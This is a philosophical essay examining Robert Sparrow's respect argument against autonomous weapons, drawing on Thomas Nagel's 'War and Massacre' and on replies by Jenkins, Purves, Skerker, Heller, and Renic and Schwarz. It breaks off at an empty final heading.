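# The respect argument against autonomous weapons: Sparrow's use of Nagel

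## What did Nagel say we owe an enemy we kill?

In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow defends the respect argument, a moral objection to autonomous weapons. He argues that a commander who sends such a weapon to kill people fails to respect the enemy's humanity, however accurate the weapon is. But if a pilot kills one soldier with a missile and a robot kills another with an identical missile, the soldiers' wounds and suffering are the same, so it is unclear why the second death would be a greater wrong.

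Sparrow defines an autonomous weapon as one that can find and choose targets without human oversight, and that is complex enough to leave some uncertainty about whom it will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly. The puzzle about the missiles belongs to jus in bello, the part of just war theory that governs how armies fight a war rather than whether they may fight it. Seth Lazar's entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three traditional principles. Distinction (Lazar calls it discrimination) allows direct attacks only on combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids side effects on noncombatants that are too grave for the goal of the attack, and necessity requires the least harmful means that will achieve that goal. These principles protect noncombatants but, as Lazar points out, put no limit on killing combatants, so a robot that hits an enemy soldier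 in an empty desert satisfies all three. Anyone who still thinks the attack is wrong needs a deeper account of what the rules are for, and Sparrow takes one from an essay by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel.

### Outcomes and deeds

In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) argued that some restrictions on warfare have a moral basis that does not depend on their usefulness. He was writing about Vietnam, and he thought condemning the My Lai massacre needed no elaborate theory, because the killing served no strategic purpose. Atrocities that might work are harder cases. A commander may believe that torturing one prisoner will prevent a disaster, or that obliterating one village will end a campaign of terrorism, and still suspect that he ought not to do it.

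Nagel explains the conflict by separating two kinds of moral reason. Utilitarian reasons concern what will happen, and require one to bring about the most good and the least evil. Absolutist reasons concern what one is doing. Absolutism, as Nagel uses the term, holds that some things, including murder and torture, may not be done to people whatever the consequences. An absolutist can care a great deal about results, and will pursue good ones unless that means breaking a prohibition. On this view, someone who treats a massacre as an option has already made a mistake, whether or not they calculate its benefits correctly.

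Utilitarians can also care about the enemy. Richard Brandt, who defended utilitarianism against Nagel, gave a talk at West Point in 1980 that was printed in *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium* (Rains and McRee 1980). He wanted armies to adopt whichever rules would probably do most for the long-term well-being of everyone affected, including enemy soldiers, who he said had the same right to life as American ones. His example was a rule in the US Army's manual for field commanders that barred using an atomic weapon where it would cause more than 5% civilian casualties, except in great emergencies. But Brandt counts the enemy's well-being only as part of a total, so the two missile deaths are equally bad unless using robots changes something else in that total. Absolutist reasons allow for a difference between the deaths because they concern what the attacker does to this particular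 person.

Nagel's absolute prohibition covers what we deliberately do to people. He argues that it could not cover bringing about any innocent death, because sometimes innocent people will die whatever one does, as when there are too few lifeboats. Catholic moral theology makes a similar distinction in the doctrine of double effect, between a death that one intends, as an end or a means, and a death that one foresees as a side effect. Nagel found the doctrine useful but too easy to manipulate. If a pilot bombs a village of a hundred people because twenty of them are guerrillas, one can describe the other eighty deaths as the means of killing the twenty, or as a side effect of bombing the area where the twenty happen to be. He preferred to leave the distinction unanalysed and to say that the pilot plainly slaughters the civilians, whereas a doctor who gives the only dose of a medicine to one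 of two patients does not kill the other.

### Hostility as a relation between persons

Nagel explains these prohibitions by starting from the idea that war and aggression are relations between persons, so hostile treatment must be justified by something about the person who receives it. It follows that we can fight a man, even kill him, while still treating him as a person. If fighting always meant ceasing to treat the enemy as a person, there would be no case for restraint once a war began, and the only choice would be between pacifism and unlimited slaughter. Nagel thinks nobody believes this about fights between individuals, and he sees no reason to believe it about wars between nations.

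Nagel supports his view with the ordinary idea of fighting dirty. A candidate who is convinced that his opponent's election would be a disaster could blackmail him over his wife's alcoholism, have helpers flatten his supporters' tyres on election day, stuff the ballot boxes, or have him assassinated. Some of these are crimes and some may backfire, but Nagel also objects that they target whatever happens to be vulnerable, which has nothing to do with what makes the man an opponent. Similarly, a passenger arguing with a taxi driver over an excessive fare should not mock the driver's accent or smear chewing gum on the windscreen, even if the driver behaves worse. Nagel thinks hostility should be directed at the person who provokes it, and at what is provocative about that person.

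Nagel thinks these cases reflect a principle about how people should treat one another. Whatever we intentionally do to someone must be "aimed at him as a subject", and we must intend him to receive it as a subject. The act should express an attitude to him and not merely to the situation, and he should be able to recognise that attitude and see that he is its object. This report uses "interpersonal relation" for what the principle demands, which is that one person's act is aimed at another as a subject and responds to something about that other person. Nagel's wording covers both the attacker's aim and what the victim could recognise, and later writers disagree about which of them matters.

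The relation does not have to be face to face. A surgeon cuts into a patient who cannot respond, but the operation is part of a treatment that one could offer the patient in person and that he could accept as a response to his needs.

Nagel then tries to connect the principle with a test of whether the attacker could justify the act to its victim. A rescuer who leaves one person in a fire to save several others could tell that person why. A soldier with a bayonet could say to an enemy, "It's either you or me." But a torturer cannot tell a prisoner that his fingernails must be pulled out because it is essential to get the names of his confederates, and no one could have told the people of Hiroshima that they had to be incinerated to give the Japanese government an incentive to surrender.

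Nagel admits that this test is weaker than it looks. A convinced utilitarian would willingly say such things to the prisoner and expect a reasonable prisoner to understand. Nagel replies that these are really justifications to the world at large. He suggests that doing something horrible to a person puts one in a special relation to that person, which one may have to defend by pointing to other features of the same relation. He adds that this idea needs much more development. It also seems to depend on the earlier distinction between doing something and letting it happen. The rescuer and the torturer both appeal to the good of other people; the difference is that only the torturer does something terrible to the person he is addressing.

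### Whom one may attack, and how

The principle limits both the choice of target and the manner of attack. Nagel's main example for the choice of target is a man throwing hand grenades at your position. Firing a machine gun at him still treats him as a human being, because the attack answers the threat he presents. If his wife and children were nearby, machine-gunning them instead would distract him and let you capture him alive and in safety. But they threaten nobody, and you would be using them purely as a means of getting at him.

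For Nagel, Hiroshima was the same act on a larger scale. He argues that the bombing wronged the civilians, who posed no threat, and that it also failed to respect the Japanese government and armed forces, because it put pressure on them by attacking the everyday life and survival of their countrymen instead of their military capacity. The second claim matters for the debate about robots because it means an attacker can disrespect even an enemy he is entitled to fight.

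The same reasoning supports the principle of distinction. "Innocent" here means currently harmless and has little to do with moral guilt. A conscript driving a tank towards you is a target even if he feels only love, while a wicked hairdresser who supports the enemy's policies is not. Nagel also applies this idea to people who support an army. Those who supply its weapons contribute to the threat, but those who supply its food serve soldiers' needs as human beings and so are not proper targets, even though a starving army cannot fight.

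Nagel also argues for limits on how combatants may be attacked, though he is less sure about these. He starts with medics, who he thinks should be immune even though shooting them might be efficient. They attend to needs that any human being has, and our quarrel with a soldier is not with his existence as a human being. He objects to certain weapons for a related reason, which is that they "attack the men, not the soldiers". Dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, do far more damage than the combat situation requires. He calls the use of flamethrowers and napalm an atrocity in every circumstance he can imagine, whoever the target is, because burns are so painful and disfiguring.

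The law largely agrees with Nagel. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005), a summary of research for the Red Cross, lists a total ban on bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. Its rule on incendiary weapons is less strict than Nagel's view, since armies may use them against people when no less harmful weapon could feasibly put those people out of action. Its general rule on weapons forbids superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering, so it concerns the harm itself, while Nagel's standard concerns what the harm is directed at. In his examples the two standards coincide, because a weapon attacks "the man" by injuring him more than is needed to stop the soldier.

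In a footnote, Nagel observes that ordinary bullets kill and that nothing is more permanent than death. He writes that he is not at all sure why we may try to kill those who are trying to kill us, rather than only try to stop them with force that may also kill them. This leaves a significant gap in his account of respectful killing.

### The bureaucratic operation

Neither kind of example settles the puzzle about the missiles. Both victims are combatants, so both are legitimate targets. The same explosive kills both, so the robot's missile cannot be objectionable in the way that napalm is. If the robot's victim suffers a special wrong, it must lie in the attitude behind the attack, or in the lack of one.

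According to Nagel, hostile acts can express only a narrow range of attitudes, which respond to what a person is like or is doing, or at least to what the attacker believes about this. Without such an attitude, an attack becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". The attacker may be striking one person to get at someone else, or he may feel no hostility towards anyone and be taking the easiest path to a goal, with people in the way. In both cases he operates on the victim rather than facing him, without the wider relation of care that surrounds surgery.

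Nagel uses the word "bureaucratic" again when he contrasts two pictures of the moral agent. An absolutist sees himself as a small being who interacts with others in a large world and owes his justifications to them. A utilitarian sees himself as a benevolent bureaucrat who distributes benefits to countless others, and his justifications are administrative. The word refers to this kind of justification, not to distance or machinery. A gunner who shells an enemy battery from miles away because it is shelling his own side can satisfy Nagel's principle, while a man who knifes a bystander to frighten a crowd violates it. The case against robots draws on this passage because, as Sparrow argues, when a machine selects the target there may be no person who stands in the required relation to the one who dies.

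### How much Nagel claimed

Nagel introduces his central principle as "roughly this", says that it will not give a clear answer in every case, and allows in a note that convention helps to settle what falls under it. He calls the whole essay a "somewhat qualified defense" of absolutism. He thinks one should keep to the prohibitions unless the utilitarian reasons for breaking them are overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain. When they are, it may become impossible to remain an absolutist, but the person who then does the terrible thing still cannot claim a justification for it. Nagel also thinks there may be situations, which he calls moral blind alleys, in which every course open to someone is wrong. He accepts that this means giving up the assumption that people are always able to do what they ought.

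Others in the same debate rejected that conclusion. Walzer (1973) recounts in *Political Action* that Brandt thought one could always find a permissible course through guidelines and calculation. R. M. Hare explained the apparent dilemma as a clash between simple principles learned in moral education and a higher level of reasoning that resolves it. Walzer himself accepted the dilemma but rejected absolutism. In his view, a leader who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find hidden bombs may do the right thing in utilitarian terms and still be guilty of a moral crime. An argument built on Nagel faces the same difficulty, because even if it showed that no military gain can justify killing by robot, it might still leave a commander without a blameless option if the alternative were catastrophic.

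In 1972 Nagel was criticizing aerial bombardment, napalm and nuclear arsenals, not autonomous weapons. In a note, he wondered whether modern war might be too impersonal and large-scale to be an acceptable form of hostility between people. If so, absolutism would amount in practice to pacifism. He didn't pursue the idea, and added that he doubted whether a technology dictates its own use.

Much later, Nagel wrote about remotely piloted drones in the London Review of Books. He observed that they are more selective than older weapons and kill fewer bystanders, yet many people react to them with visceral disgust. He suspected that people react this way because the killing is so personal and individualised. This fits awkwardly with his earlier essay, in which he criticised attacks that had stopped being personal.

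## Why does Sparrow think a killing by robot lacks respect?

An antipersonnel mine "decides" when to explode only in the sense that pressure on a plate sets it off. A machine with human mental capacities would decide in the full sense, but in 2016 engineers were far from knowing how to build one. Sparrow is interested in weapons between these extremes. His argument concerns killings in which such a weapon, rather than a human being, picks the victim.

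His definition requires a lack of human oversight and some uncertainty about whom the weapon will attack and why. The oversight requirement matches the US Department of Defense's definition, but on its own it would also cover the Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Sparrow adds the uncertainty requirement to exclude automatic systems like the Phalanx, whose reasons nobody has to speculate about. He has in mind machines whose behaviour people could explain only case by case, by guessing at "reasons" for it. In a manuscript of the article, he writes that we would struggle to account for these weapons without taking an "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating a thing as if it had beliefs and goals. The clearest example is a weapon whose behaviour comes largely from machine learning, though he does not limit the definition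 to that.

Other writers leave this uncertainty out of their definitions. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, use the Red Cross's definition, which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The omission matters because uncertainty about why a weapon attacks may be the best way to distinguish Sparrow's weapons from missiles and mines.

### When accuracy is not the problem

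Many early objections to robot weapons concerned mistakes. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who helps develop such weapons, argues that they could one day obey the rules of war better than soldiers do, partly because fear and anger do not sway them. Sparrow doubted this for most battlefields. He thought a machine would struggle to tell a man with an assault rifle from a man with a folded umbrella, or a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. Even good sensors would not be enough, because in many places men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. Some people proposed having the robot contact a human operator whenever it was unsure. Sparrow answered that if we cannot trust a machine to make ethical judgements, we cannot trust it to recognise when its judgements are unreliable.

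Sparrow's remarks about machine perception are now dated. In 2014 a policy commission on drones, whose members included retired senior RAF officers, concluded that nobody could yet program autonomous weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions in ground operations. Its chair, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, treats that conclusion as a judgment about the machine learning of the time. In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves already thought that programs such as AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, had made Sparrow's doubts moot. They argued that machines could outperform people whether or not the machines understood what they were doing.

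Sparrow grants that robots might pick targets reliably in restricted settings, so his objection does not depend on those doubts. Few civilians are present in submarine battles, military aircraft are fairly easy to tell from civilian ones, and tanks have distinctive outlines and radar signatures. An army could also confine a robot to a "kill box" where destroying any military object would be justified. Sparrow still worries about crews who have surrendered or can no longer fight, but he concludes that these weapons are not inherently indiscriminate.

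He also sets aside the worry that robots make war too easy to start, since remotely piloted drones raise it as well. He needs an objection that is specific to autonomous weapons and would apply even to a robot that killed only people who were legitimate targets.

### "There is no one who decides"

Sparrow's first route to such an objection goes through the question of who makes the decision to kill. We can set it out in steps:

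1. A killing in war is permissible only if the killer keeps an interpersonal relation with the victim, as Nagel's principle demands.
2. Keeping that relation requires someone to acknowledge what makes the victim a legitimate target.
3. Only a moral agent can acknowledge this, and an autonomous weapon is not a moral agent.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, "there is no one who decides" whether that person should live or die.
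5. So the relation is missing, and the killing is wrong even if the victim was a legitimate target.

The second step rests on Sparrow's reading of the principle of distinction. In his view, an attacker who asks whether someone is a noncombatant acknowledges that person's humanity by granting that they might have a right not to be attacked. A machine could sort soldiers from civilians perfectly without anyone having asked that question. Sparrow describes the attacker and the person he might attack as members of the "kingdom of ends", Kant's ideal community of rational beings who treat one another as ends and never merely as means. Sparrow extends this relation to bystanders who might die in an attack on someone else, which goes further than Nagel, whose principle concerns what we do to people intentionally.

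Sparrow's reason for thinking that a robot could not supply the acknowledgement comes from his criticism of Arkin's "ethical governor", a component that would make a weapon comply with ethical rules. Sparrow objects that ethics is "a realm of meanings". A set of rules might separate murder from lawful killing, but he thinks it would not capture why murder is a great evil, which depends on its place in a wider network of moral and emotional responses. A machine might therefore follow every rule without acknowledging the person it kills. The successes of AlphaGo do not answer this objection, because they show how well a machine can perform and Sparrow is asking whether anyone has recognised the person killed.

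The fourth step is less secure. Somebody decided to launch the weapon, presumably to kill enemy soldiers, but nobody decided that this particular soldier should die. The argument works only if Nagel's principle requires a decision about the individual, and the gunner in Nagel's own example, who shells an enemy battery from miles away, does not seem to make one.

### Is the robot the killer or the weapon?

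Sparrow raises the main difficulty himself. If we say that no one decides, we treat the robot as though it were doing the killing. But unless the robot is a moral agent, we could equally well regard it as a tool that one person uses to try to kill another. The relation that matters would then be between the officer who launches the weapon and the people who die, and it may be present even though it would be absent if the robot were the killer.

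Sparrow argues that an officer could stand in that relation to people she has not picked out. He compares the robot with weapons that armies already use. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away is very unlikely to know who is there, though Sparrow adds in a note that she should be suitably confident that they are legitimate targets. Someone who lays a landmine knows even less, because nothing has yet settled who will step on it. If these people can respect their victims, Sparrow does not see why the commander of a robot could not, even when she does not know who its victims will be and that is still undecided.

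Sparrow admits that the comparison could also count against the older weapons, since killing with missiles or mines may lack respect too. People often feel uneasy about killing strangers from a great distance, and the Ottawa treaty bans antipersonnel mines. But just war theory has not decisively rejected every weapon of this kind, so it would seem illogical to reject robots on these grounds alone.

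The ban on mines does not settle whether they are disrespectful. Sparrow points out in his rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), that an army can use mines to defend a fixed installation, in marked areas fenced to keep civilians out. A soldier who storms the installation and steps on one dies because he was attacking it, and the person who laid the mine could have told him so in advance.

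This suggests a difference between autonomous weapons and the missile and mine. In those two cases the uncertainty is about whom the weapon will kill, but Sparrow's definition also includes uncertainty about why. The missile officer knows why the people at the coordinates are targets, and the person who lays a mine knows what will set it off. The commander of an autonomous weapon may not know which feature of a person will lead the weapon to attack. On Nagel's account, that should matter more than not knowing who the victim is, because a hostile act has to respond to something about its victim.

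### Can a machine come between killer and victim?

Sparrow doubts that the robot is merely a tool. In an interview for *Ethics & International Affairs*, which published his article, he said that with these weapons the system itself in some sense determines who should live or die. The more advocates praise robotic weapons for making complex decisions without a human operator, he thinks, the harder it is to believe that the weapons connect the officer to the victim directly enough for Nagel's relation. Even a machine without moral agency might have enough agency, or imitate it well enough, to disrupt the "transmission" of the officer's intention.

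This worry grew out of Sparrow's earlier paper *Killer Robots* (2007), in which he asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. As Skerker, Purves and Jenkins reconstruct his argument in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, it starts from the premise that we may not wage war unless we can justly hold someone responsible for the enemy deaths we cause. Sparrow argues that we could not justly blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes. Since there is no other plausible candidate, no one can fairly be held responsible for these deaths. The idea of such a "responsibility gap" goes back to Andreas Matthias, who wrote about learning machines in general. Sparrow connects it with respect by arguing that where such a gap exists, it is not plausible that the commander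 acknowledges the humanity of the people the machine kills.

Jenkins and Purves had replied that if a robot never made a mistake, it would be mysterious why it should matter that no one would be accountable for one. The reply is incomplete, because the premise covers every enemy death, not just the mistaken ones. But it does show that the responsibility gap is most plausible for mistaken killings. When a robot kills the sort of person its commander sent it to kill, holding the commander responsible seems to pose no difficulty. By 2016, Sparrow had become cautious about the argument. He suspected that it needs a richer kind of autonomy than his definition requires, and he conceded that at least some of the weapons then in development would probably have no agency at all. He wrote that those weapons arguably do transmit their commanders' intentions.

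Jenkins and Purves restated Sparrow's objection as the claim that using an autonomous weapon prevents the interpersonal relation because no one decides whether the target should live or die. They argued that the difference between these weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory, and so cannot make a moral difference. In his rejoinder, which Skerker and colleagues quote, Sparrow answered that the robot's agency would "intervene", so it would be implausible to say that the person who launched it had killed anyone at all.

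Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine could break the link between the officer and the victim in this way unless it were a full moral agent. But a full moral agent would belong to the kingdom of ends and could itself acknowledge what makes an enemy soldier a legitimate target, so the relation would then hold between the robot and its victim. Sparrow therefore needs the robot to have enough agency to break the officer's relation to the victim, but too little to have that relation itself.

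A person who kills using something that has agency, but not moral agency, still seems to be the killer. Suppose a soldier releases an attack dog into an enemy trench. The dog has some agency, since it wants things and goes for one man rather than another, but the soldier has plainly attacked that man. Likewise, an adult who sends a small child to plant a bomb is a killer, even though the child can make choices. So I think Sparrow claims too much in his rejoinder.

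Sparrow could rely on a weaker claim, though. The soldier with the dog has attacked whichever man it bites, but he may have had no attitude to that man in particular and no idea why the dog went for him. A commander could likewise be the killer, and bear full responsibility, without having responded to anything about the person who died. In that case, the commander's ignorance of why the weapon attacked breaks the relation, even if the machine has no agency.

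Writers disagree about how well commanders would understand why a weapon attacks a particular person. Renic and Schwarz quote Heller, who says that these weapons do not decide anything and "simply execute the targeting rules that humans have programmed into them". If so, a commander could in principle learn the rules. Renic and Schwarz call Heller's description true but incomplete, because engineers have to train such systems as well as program them, and frequent updates make them hard to verify. A commander might then have good statistics about whom a weapon attacks but be unable to explain why it attacks them.

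Even so, the commander's ignorance is a matter of degree. Suppose he sends a robot into a stretch of sea where the only submarines belong to the enemy. He knows why anyone it kills was a target, even if he doesn't know what sonar pattern prompted the attack. This puts him in much the same position as Nagel's gunner. A commander who sends a robot into a city to look for insurgents may not know why the people it kills were targets. But Sparrow already had objections to robots in cities, based on error, and needed a new argument for places like the sea, where his first route is weakest. His other route, through shared social understandings of respect, does not require the robot to be the killer.

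### Systems with people in them

Human soldiers can also kill people without attending to them. Renic and Schwarz place autonomous weapons in a longer history of systematic killing, in which an organisation sorts people into a category and then kills the people in it. One of their examples is the Second Boer War, in which British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. Renic and Schwarz argue that such killing greatly reduces the possibility of interpersonal connection, because the category hides the differences between people that might show an attack to be unjust.

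Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons continue this history because they also work by fixed categories, but depart from it because they act in seconds and leave less room for human judgement. They expect this to weaken the moral agency of the people who use the weapons as well as the status of the targets. This is partly a prediction about how armies will behave, whereas Sparrow's claim is about what is wrong with a single attack. The history also complicates his first route, because the men who took part in Kitchener's drives were moral agents who could decide whom to shoot, and their presence did not guarantee respect.

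In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support Systems* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019), C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel at the US Army War College, defends Sparrow against the military analyst Paul Scharre, who had called the appeal to dignity "almost bizarre" because no tradition gives combatants a right to a dignified death. Pfaff replies that respect requires a decision-maker who can consider reasons not to kill, and that the objection is not about how horrible the death is. He compares the robot to a machine that passes sentence in court. The machine might process more data than a human judge, but it could not put itself in the defendant's position and ask whether it would have done the same. Human beings can also find reasons for mercy that nobody listed beforehand.

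Another problem with this version of the argument is that it applies to ordinary weapons too. Christof Heyns, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, objected that the target of a robot cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. But neither can the target of a cruise missile, and Pfaff concedes that an Islamic State fighter would have no idea whether a human or a machine process had led to the bomb that struck him. Pfaff concludes that respect is possible even when the machine makes every decision, because of the lives it might save.

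Sparrow also considers decision support systems, which recommend an action and leave a person to approve it. In his view, the people who make the final decision maintain respect for those it affects, although the machine still mediates the relation between them. Such systems may help with much more than choosing targets. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a Pentagon memo of January 2026 envisages AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". Sparrow has written a further essay on the wider subject, *Robots and Respect Revisited: From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations*.

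With decision support, a person does decide whom to kill, but that may not be enough for respect. In 2021 General John Murray asked a military academy audience whether a human could pick out which robots in a swarm to engage and then make a hundred individual decisions. If the targets were people, an officer who approved a hundred recommendations in a minute would have decided that each of them should die while knowing almost nothing about any of them. A missile officer who has studied one target for a week may stand in a closer relation to the people there, even though she never chooses among them.

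## Does a more accurate robot still wrong the soldier it kills?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could obey the rules of war better than human soldiers do. He argues that robots will lack fear and anger, have better sensors, combine information faster and take greater risks to be sure of a target. A nervous sentry may shoot at an approaching car because he could be killed if he waits, but a robot could wait. Arkin also cites the attitudes and behaviour of American soldiers in Iraq as evidence that people are quite bad at fighting ethically. He thinks we should use a robot if it would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces, even if it makes mistakes.

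Renic and Schwarz dispute the comparison in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), answering Heller's defence of autonomous weapons by looking at how these weapons would work in real wars. Sparrow makes the more basic objection that Arkin has chosen the wrong standard, though he accepts that robots might one day tell targets from civilians more reliably than people do, at least in places such as the sea.

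### Two civilians or three

Sparrow points out that a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused by the fact that other soldiers in similar circumstances kill three. He suggests that the standard is perfection when innocent lives are at stake. We can reasonably expect this of human beings, even though they seldom achieve it, because any soldier could refrain from attacking civilians. A commander who sends a machine that she cannot reasonably expect to follow the rules can defend herself only by pointing to the number of deaths, a defence that works only if nothing else matters.

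Sparrow's example is about whether a killer has an excuse, but a commander has to choose whom to send. If the mission is justified and she has good evidence that one unit will kill three civilians and another will kill two, she should surely send the second, although this doesn't excuse its members for the deaths they cause. The same seems true if the second unit consists of robots. Sparrow could reply that a commander can order soldiers to obey the rules and punish them if they don't, but has to accept a robot's errors in advance. However, a commander who knows her troops' record and sends them anyway has also accepted their errors in advance.

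Another defence of the weapons appeals to consent. Brian Williams, who has written about the CIA's drone war, argues that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas prefer drone strikes to the much more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. People in a future war zone might likewise prefer robots to soldiers. Sparrow replies that their consent would count for little. They may have opposed their government, or their country may be the victim of an unjust attack, and a foreign army is offering them a choice between robots and heavily armed 19-year-olds. He thinks the attacker has in effect coerced them, and that if the argument has any force left, it comes from the lives saved.

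Coerced consent can't make an unjustified attack permissible. But if the attack is justified and will go ahead anyway, the civilians' preference for one method still seems a good reason to use it. Their preference is irrelevant to whether the attack wrongs the enemy soldiers, because nobody has asked the soldiers.

### Those spared and those targeted

Jenkins and Purves think that if an army may permissibly send soldiers on a mission, but could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending robots, then sending the robots would be consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect. Skerker and colleagues summarise the argument as drawing on Nagel's complaint that the bombing of Hiroshima attacked the Japanese government through the ordinary lives of its countrymen. An army that killed no civilians could not be guilty of that, so an accurate robot might be more respectful than conventional weapons.

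Nagel's essay supports only part of this. He objected to Hiroshima because the Americans attacked civilians deliberately. A soldier who shoots a farmer after mistaking his spade for a rifle has made a terrible error, but he has not attacked a civilian as a means of harming the enemy. Better sensors would mainly prevent such mistakes. An absolutist has good reason to prevent them too, but using a robot that spares civilians could still violate a prohibition, since Nagel also condemned using flamethrowers against soldiers.

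Sparrow replied that Jenkins and Purves consider the people the robot spares but ignore the people it targets. He counts autonomous weapons among the mala in se, means of war that are evil in themselves, because they fail to acknowledge the humanity of their targets and add to the horror of war. In a note to *Robots as “Evil Means”?* he concedes that only the most hardline thinkers would refuse to use such a weapon however many lives were at stake. Still, he writes that using it would be "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives", and that anyone willing to use any weapon as soon as it does some good does not really believe that any means are evil in themselves.

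This concession makes Sparrow's position easier to defend. A commander might be right to send the robot and still wrong the soldiers it kills. Nagel similarly thought that someone forced into a terrible act cannot claim that it has become all right. Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), calls Sparrow a "soft" deontologist, meaning roughly that he believes there are moral limits on pursuing good results but that they can sometimes be broken. Heller thinks it is ethically problematic to reject autonomous weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties and less unnecessary suffering among combatants. That criticism is much weaker given the note in the rejoinder, where Sparrow allows the weapons to be used when enough lives depend on it.

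Accuracy might also benefit the targets. Skerker and colleagues observe that a robot which reliably recognised surrender would give enemy soldiers more confidence that they could surrender safely. The article *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* raises the possibility that modern weapons that kill at once might reduce violations of dignity, since imprecise weapons have left many soldiers to die slowly without medical care. But the quicker death comes mostly from the munition, which a human could fire just as well. Recognising surrender is more important, but it protects a soldier only once he is no longer a target, and does not show that the robot respects him while he is still fighting.

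### Is respect about the target or the attacker?

In a footnote, Skerker and colleagues suggest that Sparrow has misread Nagel, who they think is concerned with the person who suffers the violence, not the agent who inflicts it. On this reading, an attacker respects someone by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and disrespects him by targeting him for his ethnicity or for being in a certain area. They admit that Nagel must have assumed a human being would do the targeting, but they say a sophisticated robot could make the same distinction.

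Some of Nagel's wording fits this reading. He says that we must justify hostile treatment by "something about that person which makes the treatment appropriate", and a machine could select people who have that feature. But the feature he has in mind is the threat a person poses, not the person's choices. His conscript driving a tank is a target even though he may have chosen nothing and may feel only regret. Skerker and colleagues could easily accept this correction, since a robot might detect threats at least as well as it detects choices.

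Nagel's principle itself is harder for them to accommodate, because it also concerns the attacker's intention and attitude. Nagel says that hostile attitudes respond to "real or presumed" characteristics of the victim, and it would be odd to include presumed ones if respect depended only on what the victim was really like. An attacker who shoots a man because he honestly but wrongly believes the man is about to throw a grenade has responded to him in the way Nagel describes, even though the man was harmless.

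An attacker can also shoot a legitimate target without the appropriate attitude. Suppose a sniper shoots an enemy soldier only to test a new rifle. The soldier is armed and dangerous, so an accurate targeting system might have selected him too. It is hard to say what the sniper did wrong on the reading in the footnote, but Nagel would call the shooting a bureaucratic operation.

So Sparrow's reading is closer to the text, but it doesn't follow that Nagel's principle condemns every robot. A sufficiently accurate robot would satisfy the principle if respect depended only on the target. If respect also depends on an attitude, some person must have that attitude, but Nagel doesn't say that it must be whoever or whatever singles out the victim. The officer who launches the robot could have the attitude, provided she knows why the people it will attack are targets.

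### The martial contract

Jenkins and Purves later came to think that Sparrow was right to worry that machines cannot acknowledge their targets, but that he had not identified why this matters. With Skerker, they proposed a repair, starting from the question of why soldiers may kill each other at all. Their answer uses the moral equality of combatants, the view that soldiers on both sides are equally permitted to fight and equally liable to be attacked, whichever side has the just cause.

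Their model is the police. People have a duty to support just institutions, which protect everyone's rights, and part of that duty is to give up certain claims against the officials who run them. A resident gives up some of her claims against arrest, so officers who follow the rules can arrest her without wronging her. The duty extends abroad, so a tourist must obey foreign police. In war it extends to foreign armies. By enlisting, a soldier takes on a role in which we can model him as giving up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and they give up the same right against him. This exchange is the martial contract. He does not give up the right against everyone, so a civilian who shoots him without good reason still wrongs him.

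The case against robots then runs as follows:

1. A soldier gives up his right not to be attacked only to agents who can bear duties.
2. This is because giving up a right to someone creates a permission, and only an agent who can have duties can have permissions.
3. A robot cannot bear duties, because it cannot appreciate the value of a human life or understand rules as moral rules.
4. An enemy officer's permission to attack the soldier does not allow her to pass the task to something that could not hold the permission itself.
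5. So when she deploys a robot, the soldier still has his right not to be attacked, and she violates it.

On this account, a more accurate robot still wrongs the soldier it kills. Even if it hits only enemy combatants, it has no permission to attack them, so Skerker and colleagues conclude that "All AWS targets are illegitimate targets" (AWS are autonomous weapon systems). They also think this explains why a wounded soldier can resent the officer who sent a robot but cannot reasonably resent the enemy rifleman who shot him. The soldier and the rifleman accepted the same terms, whereas the officer did not treat the soldier as a moral equal.

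Skerker and colleagues' revision of Sparrow's argument avoids one of its problems. Many soldiers kill out of hatred or without thinking about their victims, so if respect required the right attitude each time, human soldiers would often fail too. The revision requires only the capacity to act for moral reasons. A soldier who has that capacity and follows the rules is still permitted to kill, even if his motives are bad.

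They illustrate the fourth step with a tax accountant. A client gives up some privacy by letting the accountant read her financial documents, but this does not allow him to send them to another firm. The example shows that a permission need not be transferable. But the other firm employs people who could have received her permission, so its lack of permission has nothing to do with an inability to bear duties. And few clients would object if the accountant put their figures into a spreadsheet. Whether a robot is more like the other firm or the spreadsheet is the old question of whether it is the killer or the tool.

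The training of police dogs casts doubt on the whole inference. Volunteers put on padded suits and let a handler set the dog on them. The dog can't bear duties or hold permissions, but the handler does not wrong the volunteer, because the volunteer gave the handler permission. Soldiers could in principle give enemy officers permission to use robots against them in the same way. Skerker and colleagues answer that an officer who deploys a robot does not count as targeting the people it attacks, so her permission to target them does not cover the robot's use. Even if that is true under the present contract, it does not show that soldiers could never agree to different terms.

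### Mines, conscripts and unjust wars

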